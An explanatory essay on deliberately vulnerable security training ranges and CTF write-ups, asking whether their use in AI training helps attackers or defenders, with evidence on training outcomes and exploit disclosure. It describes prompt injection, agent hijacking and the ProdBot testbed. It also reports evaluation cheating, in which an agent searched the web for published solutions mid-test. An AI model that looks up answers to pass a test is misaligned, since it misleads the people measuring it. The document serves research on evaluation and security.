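# Deliberately vulnerable training environments: do they help defenders or attackers once AI models learn from them?

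## What is a deliberately vulnerable environment, and how does it reach an AI model?

A deliberately vulnerable environment is software, or a network of computers, built with known security flaws so that people or AI agents can practise on it. Breaking into a stranger's website is a crime in most countries, so people practise on targets such as a faulty web shop on their own laptop, where they harm nobody. Teachers use these environments to show students what a flaw looks like from the attacker's side, companies test their security scanners on them, and in the past few years researchers have used them to measure how well language models can attack computers.

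Many of these environments are free and public, and so are the solutions that players post after beating them. Language models learn from public text, so material published to train defenders may also teach a model to attack, and both attackers and defenders can use that model. Whether this happens, and whether defenders still benefit more than attackers, depends on the training, the model and the people who use it.

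### Four kinds of target

A deliberately vulnerable application is a single program with many intentional security flaws. A well-known example is Juice Shop, an imitation online shop from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that works on software security. According to OWASP, the shop contains flaws from every category of the foundation's "Top Ten" list of web vulnerabilities, and many others. Players work through challenges of varying difficulty, and a score board tracks their progress. OWASP's developer guide, *Juice Shop*, describes an optional tutorial mode that leads newcomers through several challenges and explains the flaw behind each. The project page lists about 506,000 downloads.

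A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle in which the player has to recover a secret string, the flag, from a vulnerable system or a file. A computer compares the string with the right answer, so nobody has to judge the attempt. Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, a teaching platform of such puzzles. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) distinguishes "Jeopardy" events, where players solve separate puzzles sorted by topic, from contests in which each team defends its own machines while attacking the others'. The second kind is more realistic and much harder to organise.

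A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines for security exercises or tests. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes examples from a single range in one school to ranges that imitate the internet, with web pages, browsers and email. Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD* (Game of Active Directory) is a small example, a free practice lab that imitates an office network running Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. OWASP lists the main version at five virtual machines, and the lab's documentation warns users not to put it on the internet without isolation. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the British government's AI institute moved from adapting public CTF challenges to building its own ranges because those challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring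 that real defenders do.

In an insecure agent testbed, the target is an AI agent or its tools. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the output as text, and the model chooses its next command. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, an outsider places text in something the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this "agent hijacking" when the planted text leads the agent to take harmful actions.

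GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* (2026) describes one such testbed, a deliberately vulnerable coding assistant called ProdBot. It is part of a free course in which the player types ordinary sentences to try to make the assistant reveal a file it should keep secret. Over five levels, ProdBot gains web access, outside tools, a memory and additional agents. Part of its weakness presumably comes from the language model it runs on, so a level could become easier or harder when GitHub changes the model. This has no real parallel in Juice Shop, whose flaws are in its code.

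Juice Shop, picoCTF and GOAD all began as practice for humans, and AI researchers soon started using this kind of material. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers on attacks driven by language models and found that they used 18 testbeds, seven of which reused existing CTF cases. One paper took its tasks from picoCTF, and another ran its model against GOAD.

### How a model learns from such material

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, a developer has the model read an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and predict each next fragment of a word (a "token") from the text before it. Wrong predictions lead to small changes in the weights. Most pages have only a slight, general effect, but if a passage appears on many sites, the model can memorize it almost word for word.

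Some developers then continue the same procedure on specialised text. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) lists several security models trained this way. One of them, Foundation-Sec-8B, is Meta's general model Llama-3.1-8B trained on a further 5.1 billion tokens of selected security text.

Fine-tuning needs far less material. The developer collects examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers or records of solved tasks, and trains the model to imitate them. For this purpose a write-up, meaning a published explanation of how somebody solved a challenge, is almost ready-made. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, list a model called Cipher whose developers fine-tuned it on 300 write-ups from Hack The Box, a commercial platform of practice machines. (Penetration testing is attacking a system with its owner's permission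 in order to find its weak points.)

Models can also learn by trial and error in an environment, which researchers call reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely in future. CTF challenges suit this method unusually well because a submitted flag is either right or wrong. Pentest-R1, a system described by He and colleagues, combines the two methods. Its developers fine-tuned a model on 500 expert walkthroughs and then had it practise in interactive CTF environments, where it developed ways of correcting its own errors that the walkthroughs did not contain. A working copy of a challenge can therefore teach a model things no human wrote down. This practice takes a lot of resources, since a model needs many attempts and someone has to reset the target after each one.

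### From a teaching challenge to a training set

In one easy Juice Shop exercise, the player has to find the score board. OWASP's introduction to the project has a copyright notice starting in 2014, and anyone may download and copy the code. Over the years, people have posted help for stuck players. In January 2026, the organisers of the AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI agents pursue a shared goal, set their agents to work on Juice Shop. AI Digest's *Hack the OWASP Juice Shop hacking playground* (2026) reproduces the opening message, in which the organiser warned that hints and even complete solutions were available online. Challenges that agents completed with a published solution would not count.

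Programs called crawlers then follow links across the web and save the text they find. They treat a page about finding the score board like any other page. A developer who builds a pretraining set from the crawl removes duplicates and junk, but the page stays in unless the developer also removes security exercises.

Developers of security models select for such pages. *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025), which describes a model for analysing security text, filtered a broad web crawl for relevance to security, leaving about 12.2 billion tokens. A Juice Shop walkthrough would very likely pass such a filter. The model would then predict the walkthrough token by token during pretraining, and the solution would change its weights to some degree.

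Outsiders can rarely confirm that a particular page was used to train a particular model, because most leading developers do not publish their training data. *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a 2026 analysis of automated penetration testing, warns only in general terms that all publicly accessible material may end up in training sets. A better check is a canary string, a unique marker that an author puts in a document so that developers can exclude the document from training and others can later test whether a model has seen it. Makers of AI tests sometimes add one, but a student who writes up a puzzle on a personal blog has little reason to.

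According to a model-written summary on the AI Village site, the agents in the experiment finished by publishing several repositories of Juice Shop solutions on GitHub, where future crawlers will find them too.

### Contamination, deliberate training and answer look-up

People use the word "contamination" for several different things that can happen to a published solution, and the remedies differ.

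Training-data contamination is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in the data a model was trained on. It is usually accidental, as in the Juice Shop example, where the developer collected web text that happened to include the solutions. If a researcher then tests the model on Juice Shop, the score reflects memory as well as skill. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents on reverse-engineering puzzles, describes runs on picoCTF in which the agent produced a flag without doing the analysis that should lead to it. Some researchers avoid the worst-affected sources. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, the team behind the CHECKMATE system left out Hack The Box because so many write-ups of its machines are public.

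In deliberate training, the developer seeks out this material to make the model better at security tasks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) collected 6,188 write-ups from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, covering 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions between 2017 and 2025. It then had one model play the competitor and another imitate the computer's replies, which turned each write-up into a simulated hacking session with no real target. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) instead uses challenges that actually run, including one from picoCTF's 2019 competition.

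Deliberate training does not have to invalidate a test. The Cyber-Zero team excluded write-ups from any competition that its test sets covered. He et al. still see a risk when training and test competitions overlap, because a model may score better by getting used to the format rather than by improving at new problems.

In answer look-up, the agent finds a published solution during the test and submits it instead of solving the task. Its weights do not change. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a 2025 post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, calls this "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from training-data contamination. CAISI points out that look-up can occur even when a test appeared after the model's release, so the answers cannot have been in its training data. "Solution contamination" also covers answers that the test's makers left where agents could find them.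 For example, CAISI staff discovered that agents had come across a solution string in a configuration file.

A penetration tester's blog shows why the distinction matters. In *how not to test llm models* (2026), theartificialq compared several models on retired Hack The Box machines, until Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified one of the machines from its training and based its plan on the known solution. The tester switched to machines newer than the models, which may have dealt with memory, but GPT 5.3 Codex worked for an hour without success and then began searching the web for write-ups. These are two anecdotes from one person's tests, but they show that a fix for contamination does not prevent look-up. Cutting the internet connection would have stopped the search but left the memory in place. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that test makers share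 their solutions only on request, as a precaution against both.

Deliberate training probably matters most for the balance between attackers and defenders. Anyone with enough computing power and an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) can do it, whatever their purpose. Accidental contamination has a weaker effect but reaches the general models that millions of people use. Look-up mainly distorts measurements. An attacker's agent can also search for published attacks, but that benefit comes from the open web, as it always has for human attackers, and not from training.

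### What has to be true for attackers to benefit

Publishing an insecure environment helps attackers through AI training, on balance, only if each link in a chain holds. Later sections test each link.

1. The material is in the training data. Public posting makes this likely, but developers filter their data and some authors keep their solutions private.
2. The model learns something from it, and something it would not have picked up anyway from textbooks, vulnerability advisories and research papers. Recall is also different from ability. He and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 87.8% of multiple-choice questions about CTF knowledge correctly but solved only 19.5% of actual CTF tasks. Current models are far stronger at the tasks; the two abilities still need separate tests.
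3. The learning transfers to new targets. A model that can recite where the score board is has learned a fact about Juice Shop. Criminals want to get into systems that nobody has written up.
4. People can use it. The measure here is uplift, the difference in success between people with AI help and comparable people without it. A model may refuse to help, a beginner may not know what to ask, and an expert may not need the answer.
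5. Defenders gain less than attackers do. The skill that finds a hole in order to exploit it also finds the hole in order to close it. If defenders make more of that skill, publication can be worthwhile even when every earlier link holds.

Insecure agent testbeds may differ from older environments in how much material about them reaches a model and how well those lessons transfer to other targets. They are newer, so crawlers have fewer write-ups to collect. But GitHub modelled its ProdBot testbed on real tools, including its own Copilot assistant for the command line, and a solution to ProdBot consists of plain sentences. Wording that misleads one agent might work on another more easily than knowledge of a bug in one web shop transfers to the next.

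## Have training ranges made human defenders better?

People usually justify publishing deliberately insecure software by saying that it trains defenders. Those who practise on it do seem to learn, at least about the material they practised on. Hardly anyone has measured whether they then protect an employer's network better.

### What the ranges were built to teach

Hacking contests came first. Švábenský and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges*, date the format to the 1996 DEF CON, a hacker convention. According to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), the contests began as entertainment for talented hackers, and schools and recruiters later adopted them. Organisers had planned more than 170 competitions for 2020, and the US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook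 were running their own to recruit staff.

Deliberately vulnerable applications let learners practise alone. In nearly all of the following examples, the learner plays the attacker. WebGoat, another OWASP project, divides a faulty web application into lessons. Damn Vulnerable Web Application shows common web flaws at several levels of difficulty, so a learner can compare an unprotected page with a partly protected one. Metasploitable is a virtual machine full of insecure services, a practice target for the penetration-testing toolkit Metasploit. Juice Shop made practice feel like a game, picoCTF brought the contest format to school pupils, and Hack The Box lets players attack its machines over the internet.

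In Locked Shields, an exercise run by NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, the learners form "blue" teams that defend a network while a "red" team attacks it. Nearly 900 people took part in 2017, according to Maennel's master's thesis, *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises* (2017), which was written with the organisers' help. The blue teams have to monitor their systems and handle incidents, but also write reports, talk to the press and deal with legal questions. The same centre runs a smaller exercise, Crossed Swords, for red teams.

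According to *KYPO4INDUSTRY* (2020), anyone can enter a CTF, while defence exercises are for professionals, often from the military or government. Locked Shields also keeps much of its data confidential, and Maennel could not publish the teams' scores. Most of the training material that reaches the open web, where crawlers can collect it for AI models, therefore teaches attack.

### What students learn in a course

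*Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of competitions in school education, finds that students consistently gain technical skills. In one study, participants learned techniques normally taught at university, and a notable number managed quite advanced exploits. Students in another programme, run over several sessions, solved more than 70% of their CTF tasks on average. The review concludes that such skills carry over to professional settings, but it cites the same multi-session programme as support, and a high success rate on CTF tasks is not evidence of how well anyone performs at work.

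*Capture the Flag as a Learning Tool to Improve Cybersecurity Education* (2025) followed 83 university students from several fields through one CTF scenario. Knowledge of the scenario's topics rose in every group. Skills and confidence in one's own ability also rose, except among the information security students, who found the tasks too easy. The students closest to becoming professional defenders therefore gained the least, although a harder scenario might have changed that.

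Gains of this kind are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Students may do better on a second questionnaire because they have seen the first, or because the rest of the course taught them something. *EduSOC* (2026) has no comparison group either. It compares 50 participants' answers before and after they worked in a simulated security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack. *Capture the Flag for Team Construction in Cybersecurity* (2022) compares two versions of a course, identical except that one included a CTF exercise, but its measure is weaker. Students rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as that their understanding of team processes had improved.

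The best experiment, reported in *T1GER* (Glas, Kersten and colleagues, 2026), tested a defensive exercise. The researchers worked with a commercial SOC that trains its new analysts on a cyber range. The trainee receives an alert about an attack through a severe flaw in log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, and must work out from real operational data what happened and whether the attack succeeded. The researchers rebuilt the teaching software around this exercise, adding hints, immediate feedback and a leaderboard. They then randomly assigned 144 students, 77 to the new version and 67 to the old one.

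Students in the new version reported more motivation (3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.33 in the old version) and less mental strain. Those who finished in time took about 65 minutes on average, compared with 73. On a multiple-choice test immediately afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in any of the four areas of knowledge.

Glas and colleagues describe the knowledge outcomes as equivalent, which is a little too strong. They calculated that they needed 198 participants to detect a fairly small effect, but they had only 144. Students who used the new version averaged 44% on applying the lessons to other alerts, compared with 54% for those who used the old version. This was one of the four areas tested, and it is about as close as the study comes to the job itself. The gap became statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for education, English, gender and previous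 experience, but it could still be chance because they ran the same analysis on eight outcomes. The old version's students also had an analyst from the SOC in the room to answer questions, which may have helped them.

The trial compared two ways of teaching, but because both groups received training and neither took a test beforehand, it cannot show how much the exercise taught anyone. The more basic comparison, between people who trained on a range and similar people who did not, remains rare. Thirty years after the first CTF contest, *CTF for education* (2026) ends its comparison of CTF formats by asking other researchers to measure quantitatively how well the formats teach.

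### What CTF challenges leave out

An exercise may cover the wrong topics even if it teaches them well. To find out what CTF players practise, Švábenský and colleagues collected 15,963 write-ups published since 2012 and matched keywords in them to the areas of a standard university curriculum in cybersecurity. Data security, which includes cryptography, had a share of 27.6%. Human security, which covers subjects such as social engineering (tricking people instead of machines), had 8.2%, and societal security, meaning law, ethics and policy, had 3.0%.

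These shares are rough because only 54% of the write-ups contained any of the keywords, and the analysis doesn't cover the content of the rest. Write-ups also record how a player broke something, so the data leave out any teaching that followed on how to fix it. The same bias affects any AI model trained on write-ups, because they describe the attack but seldom include the discussion afterwards.

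Research on practical training also tilts toward attack. In *Applications of Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics* (2023), a review of studies that analyse data from such training, 18 papers concern the teaching of offensive skills, eight concern network security and five concern incident response. Attack is less dominant in research on security teaching in general. *What Are Cybersecurity Education Papers About?* (2019) reviewed papers from two computing education conferences and counted 23 on network security and monitoring, 17 on attacks and offensive security, and 17 on human aspects. The categories in the two reviews do not match exactly, but together they suggest that the emphasis on attack comes more from the exercise format than from what teachers care about.

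Scoring is probably part of the reason, since a flag is easy to check. It is much harder to score a sensible decision to ignore an alert, or a system design with no weaknesses for an attacker to find.

### From an exercise score to the job

Employers who recruit at competitions may well get good defenders, but the competitions didn't necessarily make them good. People who enter CTFs in their spare time are already interested and often already skilled, and would probably have done better than average without the contest. Locked Shields participants are an even more select group. In a 2017 survey, 80% of them rated their skills as medium or high before the exercise began. Scores in open contests have also recently become harder to interpret as evidence of human skill. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an AI agent that placed first in a field of student teams.

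Many evaluations rely on what participants believe they have learned. *AEGIS* (2026), which covers large defence exercises, treats "perceived learning" as the main outcome and measures it with two questions, one about improved understanding and one about confidence in performing one's role. It acknowledges that perceived and actual learning can differ in a classroom, but argues that people judge themselves more accurately after a simulation and debriefing because they get concrete feedback.

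Locked Shields provides a small check on this argument. In 2017 Maennel asked both the defending teams and the red team how well each defending team had resisted attacks on its industrial control systems. In a published sample of nine defending teams, four gave themselves the same score as the red team did, and five gave themselves a lower one. So participants do not always overrate themselves. But more than half of the sample misjudged their own performance while the exercise was still going on, and judging how much they learned is presumably harder.

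Very little is known about how the training affects people's work afterwards. Maennel sent a follow-up survey to the 19 teams from 2016, and four replied. All four agreed that they had learned something that changed or helped their work. Three estimated that their job performance had improved by 1–20%, and the fourth estimated 51–80%. Teams that benefited more from the exercise were probably more willing to answer. In the 2017 survey, where about half of the participants had attended before, 69% said they could recall a skill from an earlier exercise. That is mildly encouraging, but few could name the skill, and employers are more likely to send people back if the first exercise seemed useful.

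The organisers cannot check these answers against behaviour at work, because the participants' daily tasks are confidential. Maennel therefore proposed measuring behaviour during the exercise with five timestamps: when the attack starts, when it succeeds, when the defenders notice it, when they begin to respond and when they solve the problem. A team that gets faster from one year to the next has presumably learned something.

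The thesis applied this to one attack from 2017, in which the red team tried to take over an airport's fuelling station and spill the fuel. Thirteen of the 19 teams prevented any spill, two stopped it partway and four lost all their fuel. The thesis also reconstructs one team's timeline. The scoring system recorded a spill from 07:40 to 07:44, but the team reported noticing suspicious activity at 09:00. Either something other than a deliberate response stopped the first spill or the team's report was wrong, and the official score alone would not show this discrepancy. Comparing years is also difficult because 59% of the teams had replaced more than half of their members since 2016.

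Competition can also reward habits that would be bad at work. Locked Shields deducted points when a team reset a machine to an earlier state, so some participants struggled on with broken services. In a real incident, resetting to a clean copy is often the right decision.

Le's 2026 review of 151 works, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes a wider version of this mismatch. Researchers who study training measure engagement and how much people remember, while those who study incident response measure coordination and speed. A convincing trial would have to connect the two. A company could randomly assign new analysts to train on a range or by some other method, then count the real attacks they caught and missed over the following year. Staff turnover makes this difficult. Glas and colleagues report that entry-level analysts' average stay is often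 less than a year, and the SOC they worked with employs only 10 to 15 people, many of them interns who leave after a semester.

### Does practising attack teach defence?

Teachers who know that their exercises lean towards attack often argue that a defender who has broken into a system knows what an intruder looks for, and can test their own systems before an intruder does. *Course Material Selection Rubric for Creating Network Security Courses* (2009) describes university courses that teach hacking so that future administrators see both sides of an attack. *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (2019), by an author connected with the US Military Academy, argues for teaching attack first, and states that no earlier research had evaluated the difference between offensive and defensive teaching.

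In fact Martin Mink had tried ten years earlier. For his doctoral thesis, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (2009), he designed two introductory security courses, one built around attack techniques and the other around protection. Students took tests of awareness and knowledge, and a final practical test in which they had to find security holes. The results tended to favour the attack course, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Mink concluded that the study needed repeating with more data. The practical test also suited students who had spent the course looking for holes. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010), a conference paper that apparently reports the same study, mentions the tendency in its abstract but not the lack of significance, so anyone who reads only the abstract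 will think the evidence is stronger than it is.

A result from a New York University class points the other way. *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, 2015) analysed a two-part assignment. First, 75 students each wrote a small program to block forbidden reads and writes of a file. Each student then received everyone's programs and wrote attacks against them. The researchers ran all 325 valid attacks against all 61 working defences, for 19,825 trials. A student's attack score was the share of defences their attacks broke, and their defence score was the share of attackers who failed to break their program.

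Students who defended well also tended to attack well, but many capable attackers had written weak defences. Students who broke their own programs had typically written very poor ones. Hooshangi and colleagues suggest that courses might do better to emphasise defence, though they acknowledge that their data only show a correlation. The strong defenders may just have been better programmers. Everybody wrote the defence first, so the assignment cannot show whether practice in attacking would have improved their defences.

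Some courses drop the attacker's role or make it secondary. The 2009 rubric cites a teacher named O'Leary, who left hacking out of a practical course because he wanted to train security officers, not penetration testers. *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* (2021) describes a game for industrial software engineers that keeps the CTF format but has players write code without known vulnerabilities. Some challenges cover how an attacker would exploit a mistake, but the main task is to avoid making it.

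The case for separate practice seems strongest for monitoring. A CTF player knows that the system has a flaw and that finding it will end the exercise. An entry-level analyst spends most of the day on alerts that turn out to be harmless, and has to check each one carefully because any of them could matter. Patching and design also involve other difficulties, such as deciding which machines can go offline tonight or which features a product should not have. Experience of breaking into systems probably helps developers and software testers a good deal, since their work includes looking for flaws, but it is much less complete preparation for recognising one real attack among thousands of false alarms.

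## Has public attack material helped attackers?

Criminals can read the same write-ups and download the same practice targets as students, but hardly anyone has studied whether this helps them. Research on other public attack material, mainly code that breaks into real products and tools that penetration testers share, suggests that such material does help attackers. Whether training ranges also help them depends on what the ranges reveal that attackers didn't already know.

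### When disclosure helps security

Software engineers say that there is no security through obscurity, but a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004), an American law professor, tries to reconcile these contradictory slogans. He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. The answers to these two questions give four cases.

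| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosing security flaws is more often worthwhile for software than for a military base. An army can keep its defences secret because it knows who its people are and can order them to make changes. The maker of a popular program has thousands of customers it doesn't know. It cannot warn them without also warning criminals, and it cannot make them install a fix.

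Attackers also learn by attacking. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the theory, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but the next one walks around it and can tell others where it is. Secrecy protects less if attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. All three conditions usually hold for mass-market software, since an attacker can get a copy and experiment on it at home.

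Critics questioned how well anyone could apply the model. In a mailing-list exchange, Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected that attackers can run any program as many times as necessary, so an attack on software is hardly ever a first attempt. Swire replied that some programs run only on other people's machines, where an attacker may not have continuous access. He also agreed with Adam Shostack, who had blogged about the article, that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for producing a numerical estimate.

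### Invented flaws and copied flaws

Attackers gain little from published solutions to Juice Shop. Its makers invented the flaws, or at least the places where they occur, so a solution shows how to break into a fake shop. It may also teach a general lesson, such as that a website should not trust what visitors type into a form, but textbooks have taught that for decades. Defenders gain something too, but not in the way Swire had in mind, because OWASP leaves the flaws in the shop on purpose. The whole benefit to defenders has to come from teaching, and there is little evidence that this makes people better at protecting real networks.

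Other environments, such as Metasploitable and the log4j exercise that Glas and colleagues tested, copy flaws from real products. Attacks learned there can work on any machine whose owner has not installed the patch. Range builders mostly copy flaws that are already public, so attackers could usually have learned about them elsewhere. But a range gives them a private place to practise until the attack works, without setting off anybody's alarms.

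Swire's 2001 draft gives the example of an attacker who wants to bring down an electric grid. The attacker may need to disable several control centres in the right order and cannot simulate the full attack in advance, so hidden defences can work well. A public range that reproduced a particular grid's layout would let the attacker rehearse. GOAD doesn't reveal any particular organisation's secrets, because it imitates office networks in general. But many offices make similar mistakes, so an intruder could presumably still learn something from it.

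Keeping a real flaw secret may also achieve less now than it did when Swire wrote. In a July blog post, PentesterLab (2026), which sells security training, describes a WordPress vulnerability that others had developed working attacks for before its discoverers published their research. Attackers can find out what a patch repaired by comparing the old and new versions of a program, and language models now make this practical for any project whose code is public. If this is right, capable attackers learn very little from a training exercise released a few months after the patch.

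### What happened after people published exploit code

Exploit code is a program that takes advantage of a particular vulnerability, whether as a harmless demonstration or a ready-to-use attack tool. The largest dataset on what happens after exploit code is published comes from Kenna Security, a company whose software helps customers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Kenna commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse 59,695 vulnerabilities published between 2017 and 2020. Scans of nearly 500 organisations showed how quickly they fixed their systems, and security sensors, including some made by Fortinet, recorded attacks.

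Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) reports that exploit code was public for 6.5% of the vulnerabilities studied, and that attackers exploited 3.7%. The two groups overlapped by 1.3% of all the vulnerabilities. Attackers therefore exploited one in five of the vulnerabilities with public code, but only about 2.6% of the others. Among the exploited vulnerabilities, those with public code had almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, across six times as many organisations.

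These ratios almost certainly exaggerate the effect of publication. Researchers are more likely to write exploit code for serious flaws in popular products, which are also the flaws criminals look for. When Cyentia's analysts repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote machine, the difference grew to nearly 30 times. This made the two groups more alike in severity, but not in the popularity of the affected products. About two thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities had no known public exploit code, so attackers often manage without it.

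The first report in Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* series found that detected attacks increased fivefold when exploit code came out. This increase is harder to attribute to popularity, but people might publish code because attacks are already increasing or because a vulnerability is in the news.

The 2021 analysis also compared exploit code that appeared before the vendor's patch with code that appeared after it. Exploitation came 98 days earlier on average when the code came first. The previous volume put this gap at 47 days, but the gap grows with the length of the observation period, so the increase does not mean the problem doubled. Organisations took slightly longer to fix the vulnerabilities whose code came first, 63 days compared with 53.

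The 98-day difference may partly reflect slow vendors rather than fast attackers, because the analysts counted from the day of the patch. If attacks on two flaws begin on the same date but one vendor releases its patch three months later, attacks on that vendor's product will appear to come three months earlier. The ten-day delay in fixing may also partly reflect slow vendors, since the analysts counted it from the vulnerability's publication and nobody can install a patch that does not exist yet.

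Published code may also make attacks easier to see. Security companies can use the code to write signatures, the patterns that sensors use to recognise attacks. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, the announcement of the previous volume, acknowledged this explanation. The 2021 analysis tested it by looking for a burst of detections on the day a signature went live. For 17% of vulnerabilities the first sighting fell on that day, but it accounted for less than 0.2% of all attack activity. Better detection may therefore explain some of the early sightings, but probably not the later spread of attacks.

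*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) addresses a question closer to Swire's. It compares vulnerabilities that their finders disclosed to everyone with those that went through a more limited process. Full disclosure made a first attack more likely, sped up the spread of attacks and exposed a larger share of potential targets, but the total number of attacks did not change. A later article, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016), adds that attacks also end sooner after full disclosure.

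The two studies compare different things, which may explain why one found an unchanged total and the other a fifteenfold difference. Mitra and Ransbotham looked at how people disclosed a vulnerability, while Cyentia looked at whether anyone had published code for it. Popular products probably account for much of the fifteenfold difference. Even with an unchanged total, earlier attacks can do more damage than later ones, because fewer people have had time to install the patch. Mitra and Ransbotham also found a larger effect in periods with many new vulnerabilities, and suggest that attackers may deliberately choose times when defenders are busy.

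Published attack code has some benefits for defenders. An opinion piece in SC Media argues that it lets them study an attack before they face it, and that attacks stay poorly understood and hard to detect without careful disclosure. Cyentia's data suggest that publishing code before a patch exists is not a good way to get systems fixed sooner. But the data cover only fixing and detection, and a security team might learn things from the code that help it against the next vulnerability.

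Old vulnerabilities also stay useful to attackers for a long time, which matters for ranges that copy them. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an older paper on vulnerability research, cites work by Browne and colleagues in which the total number of exploits grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. By that rule, half of the first year's exploits happen in the first three months, and the total takes four years to double from its first-year level.

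Patching speed is just as uneven. The organisations in Kenna's data fixed half of their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities in about 22 days, but took around 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP's business software. A practice machine with a two-year-old Linux flaw may therefore still resemble many real machines.

### Attack tools that criminals borrow

Penetration testers also publish general tools, such as Metasploit, that work against many targets. People had argued for years about whether publishing these tools was responsible, but Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, observed that there was very little evidence for either view (Litvak, 2020, in *VB2020*). Litvak tried to find out which attackers used the tools.

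Litvak compiled open-source tools with many different settings to capture the forms their code could take inside a finished program. Litvak then searched for those forms in a database of millions of malware samples, as Virus Bulletin's *The OST map* describes. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), the search covered 80 projects, and Litvak added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports. The resulting public map links tools to the groups using them.

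The map included attackers of every skill level. Some had pasted in code they barely understood and forgotten to remove telltale text. More capable criminals adapted the tools to their own needs, which saved them from writing everything themselves. State-backed groups were able to write their own tools but still found public ones useful. Turla, an espionage group, had used Metasploit for two years to enter networks. Because Metasploit is public, the victim of a failed intrusion found only traces of a tool that anyone could have used.

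Attackers still use offensive security tools. BushidoToken (2024) found in *The Russian APT Tool Matrix* that Fancy Bear and Sandworm, two Russian military intelligence groups, often relied on a wide variety of them. *Obtain Capabilities*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, notes that some groups also buy commercial tools, steal them or crack the trial versions.

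Litvak's map is good evidence that attackers use public tools, but it cannot show how many intrusions would have failed, or cost more, if nobody had published the tools. Defenders also benefit when attackers share code, because they can search for it. Intezer searched for programs that contained one particular open-source library and found malware samples from the North Korean group Lazarus that hardly any security product had detected. Litvak remained undecided about publication and told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits were still missing.

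### Why a training range is different

A walkthrough of an invented flaw helps attackers much less than exploit code or a finished tool. Exploit code works on real machines the day it appears, but a Juice Shop player has to understand the principle, recognise the same mistake in another program and work out a new attack. Many people who can copy a tool cannot do that. Defenders also don't have to patch Juice Shop before attackers exploit it, so its walkthroughs don't have the timing effects measured by Kenna and by Mitra and Ransbotham.

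For these reasons, the field studies probably overstate the harm from teaching applications with invented flaws. The studies are more relevant to ranges that copy real products, particularly those that include working exploit code.

The studies could understate the harm, because data that follow each vulnerability for two years would miss the effects of skills that last longer. A patch eventually makes exploit code useless against most targets, but a person who has learned to find a type of flaw can keep using that skill for years. People can also use such skills without learning them, by asking for help from an AI model that has learned from write-ups.

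### Training applications left open to the internet

Pentera's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2026) also documents a more direct harm. It describes a search for copies of ten popular training applications, including Juice Shop and Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA), that their owners had left publicly accessible. The search returned more than 10,000 results, which were narrowed to 1,926 live applications on 1,626 servers.

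Of these servers, 974 were on the three largest cloud platforms. Pentera's researcher tested whether an attacker could get into those and go further, but did not test the other 652. The researcher obtained 109 sets of credentials for the owners' cloud accounts, some of which gave full administrative control.

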